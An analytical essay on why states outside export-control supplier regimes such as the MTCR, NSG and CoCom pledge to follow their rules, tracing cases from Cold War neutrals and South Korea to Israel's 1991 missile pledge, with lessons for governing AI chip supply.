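# Why States Outside Supplier Regimes Adopt Their Rules, and What This Suggests for AI Compute Governance

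## What supplier regimes are and why an outsider might follow their rules

A supplier regime is an informal group of exporting states that use their own national laws to apply common guidelines and a common control list to sensitive goods. Four such groups cover most of the trade that could help a country build advanced weapons: one for nuclear exports, one for missiles and drones, one for chemical and biological materials, and one for conventional arms and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A state can join only if every existing member agrees. Yet several states outside one or more of these groups, including Israel, China, India and Pakistan, have promised to follow the rules anyway. Why they promised, and how they behaved afterwards, is relevant to governing AI compute, because a handful of countries now supply the chips and machines that artificial intelligence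 depends on.

### How a regime works

Each regime rests on guidelines, which set out how a government should judge an export application, and a control list, which names the goods covered, often down to their technical parameters. In the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), for example, Category I of the list covers complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, along with their major subsystems. The guidelines set a strong presumption that governments will refuse to export these. According to Richard Speier, one of the American negotiators, cited in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018), 500 kilograms is the mass of a fairly crude nuclear weapon, and 300 kilometres is the strategic distance in the most compact theatres where anyone was likely to use one. Category II covers less sensitive parts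 and materials, which governments license case by case. The guidelines ban outright only the export of production facilities for Category I items.

Supplier regimes are not based on treaties. Brockmann and Héau explain in *The multilateral export control regimes* that the commitments bind members politically but not legally. Each government writes the rules into its own law, grants or refuses its own licences and prosecutes its own smugglers. The MTCR has no provisions for verifying compliance, and when a doubt arises the members concerned consult each other. Membership does not entitle a state to buy technology from other members. Under a "no-undercut" courtesy, a member that wants to sell something another member has refused to sell must first consult the member that refused.

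Decisions need consensus, so a single state can block a new entry on the list. Russia did this in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the regime for conventional arms and dual-use goods. According to *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), a growing number of states and the European Union responded by adopting the blocked controls on their own.

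The four regimes differ in origin and reach:

- The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) began with seven exporters, who came together after India's first nuclear test in 1974. It has 48 members. Since 1992 it has had guidelines for dual-use goods as well as for nuclear items proper, and it has required buyers of the nuclear items to accept international safeguards on their whole nuclear programme.
- The MTCR dates from 1987, when the G7 countries set it up to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It later extended its aim to chemical and biological weapons. It has 35 members, and India, in 2016, was the last to join.
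- The Australia Group formed in 1985, after a UN investigation found that Western companies had supplied ingredients and equipment for the chemical weapons used in the Iran–Iraq War. Its members are 42 states and the European Union. Russia belongs to the other three regimes but not to this one.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western states controlled technology exports to the Soviet bloc, in 1996. It had 42 members at the end of 2023. CoCom members could veto each other's exports; Wassenaar members, as the Arms Control Association notes, cannot.

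### Members, adherents and outsiders

A member (a "partner" in the MTCR, a "participating government" in the NSG) takes part in a regime's decisions. An adherent is a non-member that has declared it will follow the guidelines. An outsider has made no such declaration, though it may well control the same goods. American law uses "MTCR adherent" more broadly, to include states that have reached an understanding with the United States. The US Code's *Notification of admittance of MTCR adherents* requires the president to send Congress the text of any such understanding.

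A state can become an adherent to the Australia Group by sending a letter, but becoming a member is more demanding. The criteria on the group's *Membership* page include national controls on every listed item, adequate licensing and enforcement, and legal penalties that the applicant is willing to use.

For the NSG, a government writes to the Director-General of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, to state that it will follow the guidelines. The IAEA then publishes the letter as an information circular.

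The MTCR had no formal procedure for outside states to adhere to its rules until its annual meeting in Oslo in October 2014. Since then, a government has been able to notify the regime's point of contact, in the French foreign ministry, that it commits to controlling every item on the list. *Statement by the MTCR Chair* (Næss 2015) states that the declaration is unilateral, that members do not decide whether to accept it, and that it takes effect when the notice arrives. It also covers all later changes to the list and guidelines, so an adherent accepts in advance rules that other states will write. Næss added that adherence has no relationship to membership, whereas the NSG treats earlier adherence as one factor in deciding whether to admit a state.

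The Australia Group introduced a similar notification, addressed to its chair, in the same year. The Wassenaar Arrangement has no observer category, but it briefs non-members on changes to its lists. It invites 45 countries to these briefings, according to its *Outreach* page.

| Regime | Official adherents, with date of declaration |
| --- | --- |
| NSG | Israel (13 August 2004), India (9 May 2016), Pakistan (18 May 2016), Namibia (20 December 2016), Jordan (12 June 2017), United Arab Emirates (20 January 2022) |
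| MTCR | Estonia and Latvia (between October 2014 and October 2015), Kazakhstan (by April 2018), Cyprus (2023) |
| Australia Group | Kazakhstan (2015), Albania (2025), Montenegro (2025) |

The NSG publishes exact dates. The MTCR's *Membership* page gives only names, so the dates for Estonia and Latvia come from its *Public statement from the plenary meeting of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (2015), which welcomed the declarations both had made "in the past year". Spector listed Kazakhstan in April 2018, and Brockmann and Héau date the Cypriot declaration to 2023. The Australia Group (2026) described Albania and Montenegro as its first formal adherents since Kazakhstan.

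That makes twelve states in all, but the lists are a poor guide to who follows the rules. China is on none of them, but has agreed to apply the MTCR guidelines. Israel gave its missile pledge to the United States rather than to the French contact point. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) notes that Singapore and the Philippines have built advanced export controls, including the Australia Group's lists, without declaring anything. A SIPRI study of 49 states outside the MTCR, reported by Export Compliance Daily (2024), found that more than half had private space companies working on missile-related technology. Just over a third of those states had put a current or earlier version of the MTCR list into national law. This gives a rough count of at least nine states, at a time when the MTCR had four adherents.

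Not every adherent is outside a regime by choice. Estonia, Latvia and Cyprus, like all other EU states, are full members of the Australia Group, but they are only adherents to the MTCR. SIPRI (2023) described a stalemate in the MTCR over admitting new members, so a letter of adherence may be the most these three can get.

### What an adherent gets

According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Adherence* page, a declaration of adherence provides "no rights or privileges", and neither the group nor its members take an active part in verifying it. The group is open to telling adherents about changes to the guidelines and lists. The MTCR offers slightly more: invitations to technical meetings, briefings on list changes, meetings with the chair and access to some presentations by licensing experts. Yet an adherent has to run a licensing system, keep its list up to date and turn down sales that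 a less scrupulous competitor may then make.

The short lists of adherents are therefore unsurprising. Brockmann suggests that some governments see adherence as "second class" membership, and that others think they already meet their obligations under the chemical and biological weapons treaties and would gain little from doing more. Adherence might also limit their freedom to act. The states that do sign up probably have reasons other than what the regimes themselves offer.

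Members have reason to want outsiders to cooperate, because outsiders can sell what members refuse to sell. *The MTCR at 30* (van Ham, 2017) describes how MTCR members held back drone exports and other countries, notably China, filled the gap. Israel, also outside the regime, accounted for more than half of the world's drone exports at the time. A single powerful member may therefore reward an outsider for pledging to follow the rules, even if the regime itself does not.

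In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which complicates every later case because it obliges all states to control exports of materials related to weapons of mass destruction. The resolution doesn't set a minimum standard for national laws, so a regime's published list is the obvious thing to copy. Cyprus adopted the MTCR guidelines and list to comply with the resolution well before it became an adherent. The resolution can therefore explain why a state controls the goods on a list, but it doesn't require the state to send the regime a letter, so that step needs another explanation.

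### Five possible reasons

Access to markets is the most obvious possible motive. Suppliers sell advanced goods more readily to countries that they don't expect to leak them. Brockmann cites research that links comprehensive export controls to economic benefits of this kind, and van Ham suspects that some states joined the MTCR to enter the space-launch market and obtain Western technology. If this is the motive, the pledge should come when an industry needs something, such as before a large purchase or as a new market opens. Its wording should closely follow the supplier's own list, because the state wants the supplier to accept its rules as comparable to the supplier's own and ease trade in return. Compliance should last as long as the supplier can withhold the next licence, and weaken once the state can make the goods itself or buy them elsewhere.

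A state seeking relief from sanctions would behave differently. It would pledge after a penalty or a credible threat of one, shortly before the sanctioning government decided on a waiver. It would make the promise to that government and keep it as narrow as that government would accept. The offending shipments would probably stop for a while and resume once the penalty was gone, perhaps followed by another round of sanctions and another pledge. The form of relief matters because a standing exemption, unlike a single waiver, gives a state something to lose every year. Israel's pledge to follow the MTCR guidelines, for example, exempts it from potential American missile sanctions.

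A government that follows a regime's rules for prestige wants to be recognised as a responsible power or admitted as a member. It therefore has good reason to declare its adherence publicly and in full, emphasise its good record, and time the declaration around a membership bid or a rival's announcement. India and Pakistan sent their NSG declarations nine days apart. Afterwards, such a government is likely to put more effort into what foreigners can see, such as new laws and published lists, than into checking cargoes. Its effort may decline if the regime doesn't admit it. If governments do regard adherence as second-class status, though, a state motivated only by prestige would rarely stop there, and would probably seek membership and adhere along the way.

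In a bilateral deal, a state pledges to follow the rules as part of a package agreed with a particular government. Unlike with market access, another state with identical controls would not receive the same reward. India's nuclear agreement with the United States is the best-known example. The timing of the pledge should match the partner's own steps, and its wording should resemble a joint statement or an agreed text. Each side can hold back while the other still has something to deliver, so the state should comply best before the final delivery. After that, its compliance depends on whether the partner has anything left to withhold.

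Lastly, a state may want the controls for its own security, since missile parts sold through its ports could arm a neighbour or a terrorist group. Its pledge to follow the rules might come after a smuggling scandal or a new threat nearby, and need not coincide with a foreign offer. The state may even pass the control law years before it sends the letter making the pledge. If security is the motive, the pledge should carry no conditions, and the state should behave the same whether or not it receives a reward. It should also act against its own companies even when that costs it sales. This motive is hard to establish because a government with any of the other four motives will also talk about security, so timing and enforcement are better evidence than the text of the pledge.

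In practice the motives overlap. Spector quotes two former American officials, Robert Einhorn and Gary Samore, who attributed the missile control list China published in August 2002 to Beijing's growing sense that such weapons threatened China itself and to further talks with Washington. When two motives fit equally well, the most informative evidence is what a state does after one incentive disappears and the others remain.

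### Why a pledge is not yet a policy

A pledge is a promise to follow the rules, while implementation is the law, licensing and enforcement that carry it out. The regimes' procedures do little to ensure that one leads to the other. In Oslo the MTCR asked adherents only for notice of a political commitment. WorldECR's *Ringing the changes* records that by 2019 it also asked for notice that they had established controls consistent with the guidelines. This makes the notice closer to a report of work done, but there is still nobody to check it.

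China shows how wide the gap between pledges and practice can be. It pledged to halt missile exports in 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000, but Chinese firms kept transferring missile-related technology to Iran, Pakistan and others. A count of pledges would therefore misleadingly rank China among the most committed outsiders of the period. According to Spector, American officials have hesitated to call the transfers deliberate policy and have pointed instead to Beijing's inability to police so much trade. If they are right, more customs officers and licensing staff would do more to stop the transfers than more pressure on the leadership. If Beijing made the pledges in bad faith, a different response would be needed, but the pledges alone do not show which explanation is correct.

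A clean record can also be misleading. If a state already had strict controls before it signed, its good conduct afterwards can't be credited to the pledge. The fair comparison is with what the same state did before the pledge, and ideally also with a similar state that made none. Singapore shows that a state can have serious controls without making any declaration.

### Why AI chips invite the comparison

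"Compute" is the computing power, mostly in specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute governance is the use of control over chips, chipmaking tools and data centres to shape who develops AI and under what rules. This control depends on there being few suppliers. Nvidia, in the United States, designs most of the leading AI chips; TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the advanced ones; and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the chips' finest features. A few governments can therefore refuse a buyer something it cannot easily get elsewhere, as the founders of the NSG and the MTCR could when those regimes began.

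The comparison with AI chips has limits, because ordinary businesses buy chips in enormous numbers for harmless purposes, unlike Category I missiles, and no dedicated chip regime exists for an outsider to adhere to. The nearest existing body is Wassenaar, where Russia has a veto, so governments that want new chip controls have mostly written them into national law and then tried to persuade others to match them. The persuading government has to supply the incentive itself, through its terms for selling chips and tools or the penalties it threatens.

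## 1949–1994: neutral and Asian states apply Western technology controls

The United States had to deal with outside suppliers as soon as it began to restrict trade with the Soviet bloc. It imposed its own strict controls in 1948, then founded CoCom with most of its European NATO allies at meetings in Paris in November 1949 and January 1950. Japan joined soon afterwards, and Australia's entry in 1989 brought membership to seventeen. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes CoCom as an informal "gentlemen's agreement" whose members met regularly to negotiate lists of banned technologies. The lists covered munitions, nuclear goods and dual-use goods.

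Sweden and Switzerland could have joined CoCom but refused because they considered membership incompatible with neutrality. Austria, which Soviet troops partly occupied until 1955, and Finland, which bordered the Soviet Union, had little choice but to stay out. Yet *No room for neutrality?* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) shows from government and CoCom archives that all four cooperated with the embargo during the 1950s.

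CoCom's members had good reason to want neutral states to apply their controls. Swedish and Swiss factories could make many of the goods that members no longer sold to the East, and in the early 1950s Czechoslovak officials tried hard to buy embargoed goods through both countries. If the neutrals had traded freely, controls inside CoCom would also have weakened, because its European members were unwilling to restrict items that communist countries could buy elsewhere.

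### Why re-export was the pressure point

The neutrals depended on American technology and raw materials, and American controls still applied to many goods after they left the United States. In the 1980s, according to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* (1987), a foreign company needed approval from the US Commerce Department to re-export an American item if shipping it directly from the United States to the same destination would have required a licence. Some controls also covered goods with no American parts if the manufacturer had used American technical data. A company that broke the rules could be barred from buying American goods, and any company that traded with it in violation of the ban risked the same penalties.

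These controls on foreign-made products mainly affected Switzerland, Sweden, Austria, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, because they were industrialised but lacked export controls comparable to CoCom's. A government that let its traders pass on American technology therefore risked its own industry's supply. Washington could also hold back a whole country's orders, as it did with Sweden and Switzerland in 1951.

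### The Swiss and Swedish bargains of 1951

Switzerland first responded to an approach from the CoCom countries by setting up controls on imports and re-exports. It also agreed to keep its strategic exports to Eastern Europe at a "normal level" (*courant normal*), which in practice meant no more than in 1949–50, so it would not take over the business CoCom members had given up. The British and French governments were satisfied, but the US government wanted deeper cuts and blocked many Swiss orders for essential American goods.

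The Swiss then invited an American delegation to Bern. In July 1951 Jean Hotz, director of the Swiss Division of Commerce, and Harold Linder of the US State Department reached an oral agreement. Switzerland would limit its exports of many strategic goods to an "essential" level (*courant essentiel*). This level was lower than before, but the limits were still slightly looser than CoCom's. In return Switzerland appears to have gained little beyond normal access to American supplies.

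The agreement had little effect on Swiss trade as a whole, although machine exports suffered. In 1952 Swiss exporters did not even fill their quotas, partly because they feared American countermeasures, but also because of Soviet bureaucracy and a lack of interest in Eastern European goods. Switzerland ended the agreement in September 1954, after CoCom had relaxed its embargo, but continued to restrict trade.

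Sweden went through a similar sequence. In October 1950 it agreed to prevent re-exports of Western strategic goods to the Soviet Union. The United States also wanted controls on Swedish-made goods, and it limited and delayed sales of strategic materials to Sweden until Sweden gave in. In June 1951 the American ambassador, Walton Butterworth, and Dag Hammarskjöld, then a state secretary in the Swedish cabinet, reached an unofficial agreement. Sweden gave general assurances against re-export and promised to avoid, where possible, selling its own strategic goods to socialist countries. The government told Swedish companies to refuse orders for items on CoCom's lists unless it had approved the sale.

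### Austria and Finland cooperate informally

CoCom's members treated Austria and Finland more gently, partly because a harsh policy could have damaged their economies and strengthened local communists. The two countries could buy what they needed for normal peacetime use, while an American screening committee in each capital monitored shipments from the United States. In 1948, American and Austrian authorities had already set up a system to stop sales of strategic goods to communist countries. It became less effective in December 1955, when Austria liberalised its trade and could no longer monitor imports and exports closely.

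Finland made no official or unofficial agreement with the United States, but Finnish officials and industrialists worked quietly with the American diplomats who administered the controls. The Finns helped stop the re-export of Western goods but refused to halt sales of Finnish-made tankers and copper to the Soviet Union.

This division fits Finland's economic interests closely. Communist countries bought between a fifth and a quarter of its exports, at good profits. Re-exporting Western parts was less attractive because Finland paid for them in hard currency but received Soviet clearing roubles, which it couldn't convert. The Finns thus followed the rules where this protected their supply at little cost, and declined where it would have lost them a major market.

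### Section 5(k): treating an outsider like a member

The arrangements of the 1950s depended on personal contacts and repeated American pressure. Section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act of 1979 later established a more regular exchange. According to the US Code's *National security controls* (2015), it makes the Secretary of State responsible for negotiating export restrictions with other countries, including those outside CoCom. If the talks produce restrictions "comparable in practice" to CoCom's, the Secretary of Commerce must treat exports to that country like exports to a member. The other government doesn't have to join CoCom or announce anything publicly.

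In 1985 Congress gave CoCom members two advantages and extended both to countries with such agreements, according to the National Academies. A general licence called G-COM let American companies ship less sensitive controlled goods without applying for permission. For most other controlled goods, the Commerce Department had 15 working days to reject an application, or 30 if it told the applicant it needed longer. If it missed the deadline, the licence counted as granted. A buyer in a cooperating country could therefore expect faster and more predictable deliveries.

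Congress went further in 1988. It allowed companies to re-export American goods to a 5(k) country without permission, although the Commerce Department could still require approval for supercomputers, sensitive nuclear goods, eavesdropping devices and particular end users. It also promised licence-free exports to members and 5(k) countries that passed five tests of an effective control system:

- penalties strong enough to deter violations
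- enough technical expertise to judge licence applications and check end users
- trained officers with authority to investigate and prevent illegal exports
- documents that verify the movement of goods
- procedures for exchanging information about violations.

The Commerce Department was to review each country at least once a year and could remove it from the list. Yet the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) reports that by 1991 the executive branch had not certified any country, so neither allies nor outsiders had received the largest reward the law offered.

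Other parts of the Act gave outside suppliers some bargaining power. If the Soviet bloc could obtain a comparable product elsewhere in sufficient quantity, the Commerce Department generally had to stop requiring a licence for the American version. The president could keep the control on security grounds but then had to negotiate with the supplying country. If the talks didn't end the foreign supply within six months, or eighteen if the president certified that they were progressing, the licence requirement lapsed. A new producer could therefore end an American control by selling a comparable product to the Soviet bloc, which gave Washington a strong reason to offer it a deal. The producing country could not satisfy the Act just by adding the item to its control list, because a listing alone did not count as credible evidence of effective control.

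The United States has also used such exemptions since CoCom ended. In December 2024, it exempted Japanese and Dutch chip-tool suppliers from new extraterritorial controls because their governments had pledged similar rules.

### South Korea and the Asian traders

CoCom at first paid little attention to exports from South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan, because none of the three could make the goods on its lists. *South Korea's Export Control System* (Lee, 2013) describes how this changed in the 1980s, when South Korean companies began to produce controlled goods, such as computers with 16-bit processors, just as their government sought closer relations with communist countries. Exporters wanted new markets in China, Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union.

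The United States asked South Korea to comply with CoCom's guidelines, and on 11 September 1987 the two governments signed a memorandum. South Korea agreed to prevent unauthorised transfers of listed goods and technical data to communist destinations and to build a comprehensive control system. In return, it received preferential treatment in American licensing. An American diplomatic cable from 1993 mentions two licensing benefits but gives no details.

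The legal changes came slowly. A presidential decree of June 1987, about ten weeks before the signing, provided for import certificates and delivery verification, documents that let a supplier's government check that goods had reached the declared buyer. South Korea did not start issuing them until 1990. The memorandum entered into force in May 1989, but an amended Foreign Trade Act did not authorise the commerce minister to require permits for strategic exports until December 1992. The government announced a concrete plan for its licensing authorities in 1993, a year before CoCom ended.

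The memorandum looks like a bilateral deal that South Korea was in no hurry to carry out, at a time when its exporters wanted to sell to the countries CoCom restricted. American officials feared that it would lose interest in controls after the Cold War, but it kept developing them, which Lee attributes to its wish to contain North Korea. American pressure had not disappeared, since the two governments were still holding talks on export controls in June 1993. But the North Korean threat gave Seoul a reason to continue that was not part of the original deal.

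For Singapore, the main issue was its role as a trading centre. It was among the countries most affected by US controls on foreign-made products, and the United States negotiated with it bilaterally, as it did with Taiwan and Australia. Singapore's general law on strategic goods took effect only in 2003, so pressure on re-exports evidently did not produce the same legislation everywhere.

CoCom's members also came to see third countries as a shared problem. The National Academies' *Assessing Multilateral Export Controls* records that a high-level meeting in 1982 called for measures against the re-export of controlled technology from these countries. Around 1990, British officials still thought some kind of third-country initiative was better than none.

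### How well the controls worked

Lind and Mastanduno argue that CoCom's controls kept expanding, that technology leaked through them anyway, and that attempts to enforce them more strictly damaged American alliances.

They trace the expansion of controls partly to the difficulty of separating military from civilian technology. In 1976 an American advisory report urged the government to control manufacturing know-how as well as finished products, and the Pentagon later built a list around fifteen broad areas of technology. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington pressed its partners to restrict even personal computers with common commercial uses. Presidents also used controls to punish Soviet conduct, while members of Congress publicised sales that seemed to have helped the Soviet military.

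However, the growth was not continuous. CoCom removed many goods from its embargo lists in 1954 and 1958, including many that Finland sold to the Soviet Union. Jensen-Eriksen concludes that by the end of the 1950s, Finnish exports no longer substantially undermined the embargo. The cuts to the lists had closed this gap, which American persuasion had failed to do. Lind and Mastanduno themselves think CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow embargo.

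Their evidence on leakage is stronger. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology. The Pentagon used documents from a Soviet defector to calculate that such efforts had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Companies in member states also broke the rules. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests but agreed to sell after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment.

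CoCom may still have had some effect. A former head of the Pentagon's export control effort estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Lind and Mastanduno accept that the controls probably caused some delay but put more weight on the Soviet economy's inability to absorb and spread the technology it obtained.

The worst damage to the alliance came after Poland declared martial law in 1981. The United States imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union and applied them to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to ignore the American rules and fulfil their contracts.

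### What the neutrals' secrecy implies about prestige

Lind and Mastanduno mention the neutrals only in a note, as countries with which Washington struck side deals. The neutrals' record complicates the argument about alliances, because American pressure succeeded with them in 1951 but failed with the European allies thirty years later. Sweden and Switzerland were small, needed American goods and negotiated separately, and secrecy let them give way without a public defeat. The allies were richer, acted together and faced a public demand.

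Being outside CoCom could even make a state stricter. Polish buyers who failed to get ball bearings from Sweden obtained them from NATO countries. Jensen-Eriksen explains that neutrals had to keep proving their reliability, whereas small members such as Denmark could join with others to resist American demands. Still, the neutrals traded heavily with the East, and their controls were looser than those of full members. They supplied roughly half of all non-communist exports to Europe's socialist countries during the Korean War and close to 40 per cent at the end of the 1950s, though these figures include ordinary goods as well as strategic ones.

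The secrecy makes prestige an unlikely motive, at least if prestige means public recognition. Swiss officials warned in 1949 that if their talks with the Americans became known, they would have to deny any intention of cooperating. Swedish companies had instructions to blame a lack of capacity or raw materials when they turned down orders for embargoed goods. Both governments valued their reputation for neutrality, and openly following the controls would have damaged it.

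Finnish industrialists, many of them strongly anti-communist, used their cooperation to show Washington privately that they belonged to the Western world. But the Americans also controlled their supplies, so this motive is hard to separate from market access. Some neutrals may also have had security reasons. A British official suspected that the Swiss were "genuinely anxious not to help the Russians."

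The neutrals' public position changed after the Soviet bloc collapsed. *Target Rogue Behavior, Not Rogue States* (Cupitt 1996) lists Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland among the countries that agreed to form what became the Wassenaar Arrangement. Russia also agreed, so joining no longer meant siding against Moscow.

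## 1987–1995: the American missile sanctions law and Israel's pledge

Three of the neutrals that had cooperated quietly with CoCom joined the MTCR openly in 1991: Austria in February, Sweden in September and Finland in October. *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994) records that a Finnish official described his country's entry as part of an economic policy of securing Western technology. By contrast, the rocket programmes of Israel, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil were among those the regime's founders wanted to stop. In November 1990 the US Congress passed a law that punished foreign companies for trading in missile technology but spared the licensed exports of countries it called "MTCR adherents". This gave the four countries a reason to seek some recognised standing with the regime.

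### Why Congress wanted penalties

The MTCR began without penalties, and its members enforced the guidelines unevenly. In the winter of 1987–88 it emerged that many West European firms were supplying the Condor II project, an Argentine rocket with a projected range of 800–1,000 kilometres, although several of their governments belonged to the regime. According to *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Bowen, 1997), American intelligence found in July 1988 that the project ultimately aimed to provide Iraq and Egypt with 200 missiles each.

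Representative Howard Berman proposed mandatory sanctions in February 1989, and Senators John McCain and Al Gore introduced a broader bill that July. The Bush administration objected that the sanctions were too sweeping and would stop the president from judging missile sales case by case. Senator Richard Lugar and Henry Sokolski, a Pentagon official, worried that allied governments would stop telling Washington about dubious sales by their own companies if the information might lead to American sanctions. The exemption for adherents partly addressed this concern, since the law did not cover exports that an ally had licensed.

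Congress passed the law on 5 November 1990. By that September, Israel Aircraft Industries was already in talks with the US government about whether the bill would hinder its work on the Shavit space launcher.

### Whom the law punishes

The law applies to any "foreign person" that has knowingly traded in goods on the MTCR list since it passed, according to the US Code's *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons*. The term covers individuals, companies and government bodies that operate as businesses. The goods need no American content, but they must be of a kind that the United States would control if they were American, and they must contribute to a missile programme in a country that is not an MTCR adherent. "Missile" here means a Category I system, so help with a small battlefield rocket does not count. Receiving the goods counts as trading in them, so the president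 can punish the buyer as well as the seller.

The penalties depend on what the company traded:

| Trade | Penalty | Term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Category II items (parts and materials, mostly dual-use) | No US government contracts for missile technology and no American export licences for it | 2 years |
| Category I items (complete systems and major subsystems) | No US government contracts of any kind and no export licences for anything on the US Munitions List, the American list of military goods | At least 2 years |
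| Items in either category that substantially contributed to missile production in a non-adherent country | A ban on importing the company's products, on top of the other penalties | At least 2 years |

An arms company that relies on American orders and parts would lose one line of business under a Category II penalty, but all its business with the Pentagon under a Category I penalty.

Once the president determines that a company has broken the rules, he must impose the penalty unless he waives it as "essential to the national security of the United States". Under the law as it stood in 1991, he had to report his reasons to Congress at least 20 working days before issuing a waiver. Congress raised this to 45 working days in 1996.

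An adherent's companies face much less risk of sanctions. The sanctions do not apply to an export that the adherent's laws authorise, unless the exporter obtained the licence by fraud, or to a sale to an end user in an adherent country. The original law also barred sanctions if the adherent prosecuted the offender itself or found it innocent. An adherent government thus decides which of its missile exports are legitimate, and under the original law Washington had to accept its decision. Since a 1999 amendment, a prosecution or finding of innocence prevents sanctions only if the president certifies that the enforcement action was comprehensive and satisfied the United States, or that the finding had a sound basis.

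### How a promise turns an outsider into an adherent

This protection depends on how the US Code's *Authority relating to MTCR adherents* defines an adherent. An adherent is a country that participates in the MTCR, or one that controls the listed goods to the regime's standards "pursuant to an international understanding to which the United States is a party". A non-member can therefore get the same exemption as a member if it promises Washington that it will apply the controls and then does so.

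A unilateral declaration does not make a state an adherent under the American definition. South Africa declared itself an adherent in November 1992, but Ozga notes that the United States had recognised that status only after a bilateral accord. By the same reasoning, the notices Kazakhstan and Cyprus later sent to the regime would not meet the definition on their own.

In November 1999 Congress made the bargain less attractive to newcomers. An understanding concluded after 1 January 2000 counts only if the country either specifically agrees not to export any listed item that would contribute to missiles in a non-adherent country, or accepts that the United States may still impose sanctions for such exports. Either way, the exemption no longer protects those sales, though the country can still import missile technology without exposing its suppliers to sanctions. The director of central intelligence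 must also tell Congress whether a new adherent has engaged in sanctionable trade in the previous two years. Israel keeps the older, more generous terms because its understanding dates from 1991.

Congress named no target in these amendments. The most likely one is China, though this is an inference from the text and the drafters are not known to have stated it. The new definition could not affect members, only a country that had yet to reach an understanding Washington accepted, and China was the most important such country. Beijing had already made more than one missile pledge, but the Congressional Research Service (2002) thought it unclear whether China followed the stricter guidelines of 1993. A specific agreement covering every listed item would have removed that doubt. A separate clause in the same act fits Russia, which was by then a member but whose companies' missile exports worried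 Congress. That clause withdraws the exemption from some state-controlled exporters by reference to a foreign aid provision on the former Soviet republics.

### Israel's pledge, from September 1991 to January 1992

Israel's military trade with South Africa began before the sanctions law. In March 1987 the Israeli government decided to sign no new military contracts with Pretoria and let existing ones expire. *U.S. Report on South Africa Says Israel Has Been Selling Weapons*, by the news agency JTA, describes a US government report that concluded Israel had apparently sold weapons systems there "on a regular basis" until then, and that its government probably knew of most or all of the trade. The Los Angeles Times reported in July 1991 that Israel was still carrying out contracts from 1987 and earlier. It also mentioned reports from Washington that Israel had helped to develop South Africa's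 rocket. The sanctions law covered only transfers after 5 November 1990, so the shipments at issue were presumably late deliveries under these old contracts.

The main events followed within four months:

- **September 1991:** American officials confronted Israel over ballistic missile components it had sent to Armscor, South Africa's state arms company. David Ivri, director-general of the Israeli Defence Ministry, discussed the MTCR at the Pentagon. Israeli sources said that the United States threatened sanctions if Israel did not comply.
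- **27 September:** The United States imposed two-year sanctions on Armscor.
- **3 October:** Israel announced that it would abide by the MTCR's restrictions by the end of the year.
- **27 October:** The Washington Post reported that President Bush had waived sanctions against Israel.
- **30 October:** The Middle East peace conference opened in Madrid.
- **24 December:** The Israeli Defence Ministry announced the legal order that would put the pledge into effect.
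- **1 January 1992:** The controls came into force.

The United States imposed sanctions on Armscor on 27 September 1991 and published them on 15 October. Ozga dates the sanctions to 27 September, while JTA, citing the Post, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *South Africa Missile Chronology* (2011) date them to 15 October. Their two-year term ran from 27 September 1991 to 27 September 1993, and South Africa's foreign minister, Pik Botha, complained about them to an American diplomat on 11 October, before the notice was in print. The notice appeared in issue 199 of that year's Federal Register, the US government's daily gazette. Issue 195 of the Federal Register (1991) is dated Tuesday, 8 October, and the following Monday was a public holiday, so issue 199 came out on Tuesday, 15 October.

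The United States punished the buyer of the Israeli parts six days before Israel made its pledge, so by then the law was more than a threat. If the sanctions had begun on 15 October, the pledge would have come first. The penalties included a ban on imports from Armscor, which the law allows only when the trade has substantially contributed to a missile programme. If the United States made that finding, the seller's position was equally serious.

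The reported threat was that Washington might stop accepting Israeli bids for US defence contracts, according to a summary of the Post's reporting in the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Thursday, October 3, 1991*. At the time, the United States was paying for most of Israel's Arrow anti-missile programme. Published reports cited by Ozga suggest that Israel had hoped to put off the guidelines until the end of 1992, when it would have completed its missile-related agreements with South Africa and China. If Israel had wanted the controls for its own security, it would have had little reason to wait until those agreements were complete.

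Bush still needed a waiver for the parts, because Israel had shipped them before it became an adherent and the exemption was not retroactive. Legally, the pledge protected only exports that Israel would license in future, although a pro-Israel lobbyist told JTA that it "wipes away any past transgressions". Israel also gave up little by making the pledge. Officials at Rafael, an Israeli government arms developer, said in mid-October that the guidelines would not hinder foreign sales of the Arrow, and the Bush administration indicated that it would lift some restrictions on Israeli defence exports.

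Israel carried out the pledge within three months. The order of December 1991 required the Defence Ministry to approve all exports of missile technology and the trade ministry to license dual-use goods. It also set up a technical committee to identify items on the MTCR list and barred researchers from lecturing on their missile-related work. South Korea had taken more than five years to get from its CoCom memorandum to a law on export permits, but Israel had stronger reasons to hurry.

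### How much the peace conference mattered

According to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Sunday, October 27, 1991*, officials said that Bush took the pledge into account in sparing Israel, but also did not want to weaken its position at the coming peace conference by punishing it publicly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's chronology puts more weight on the conference and on the danger of further straining relations with Israel.

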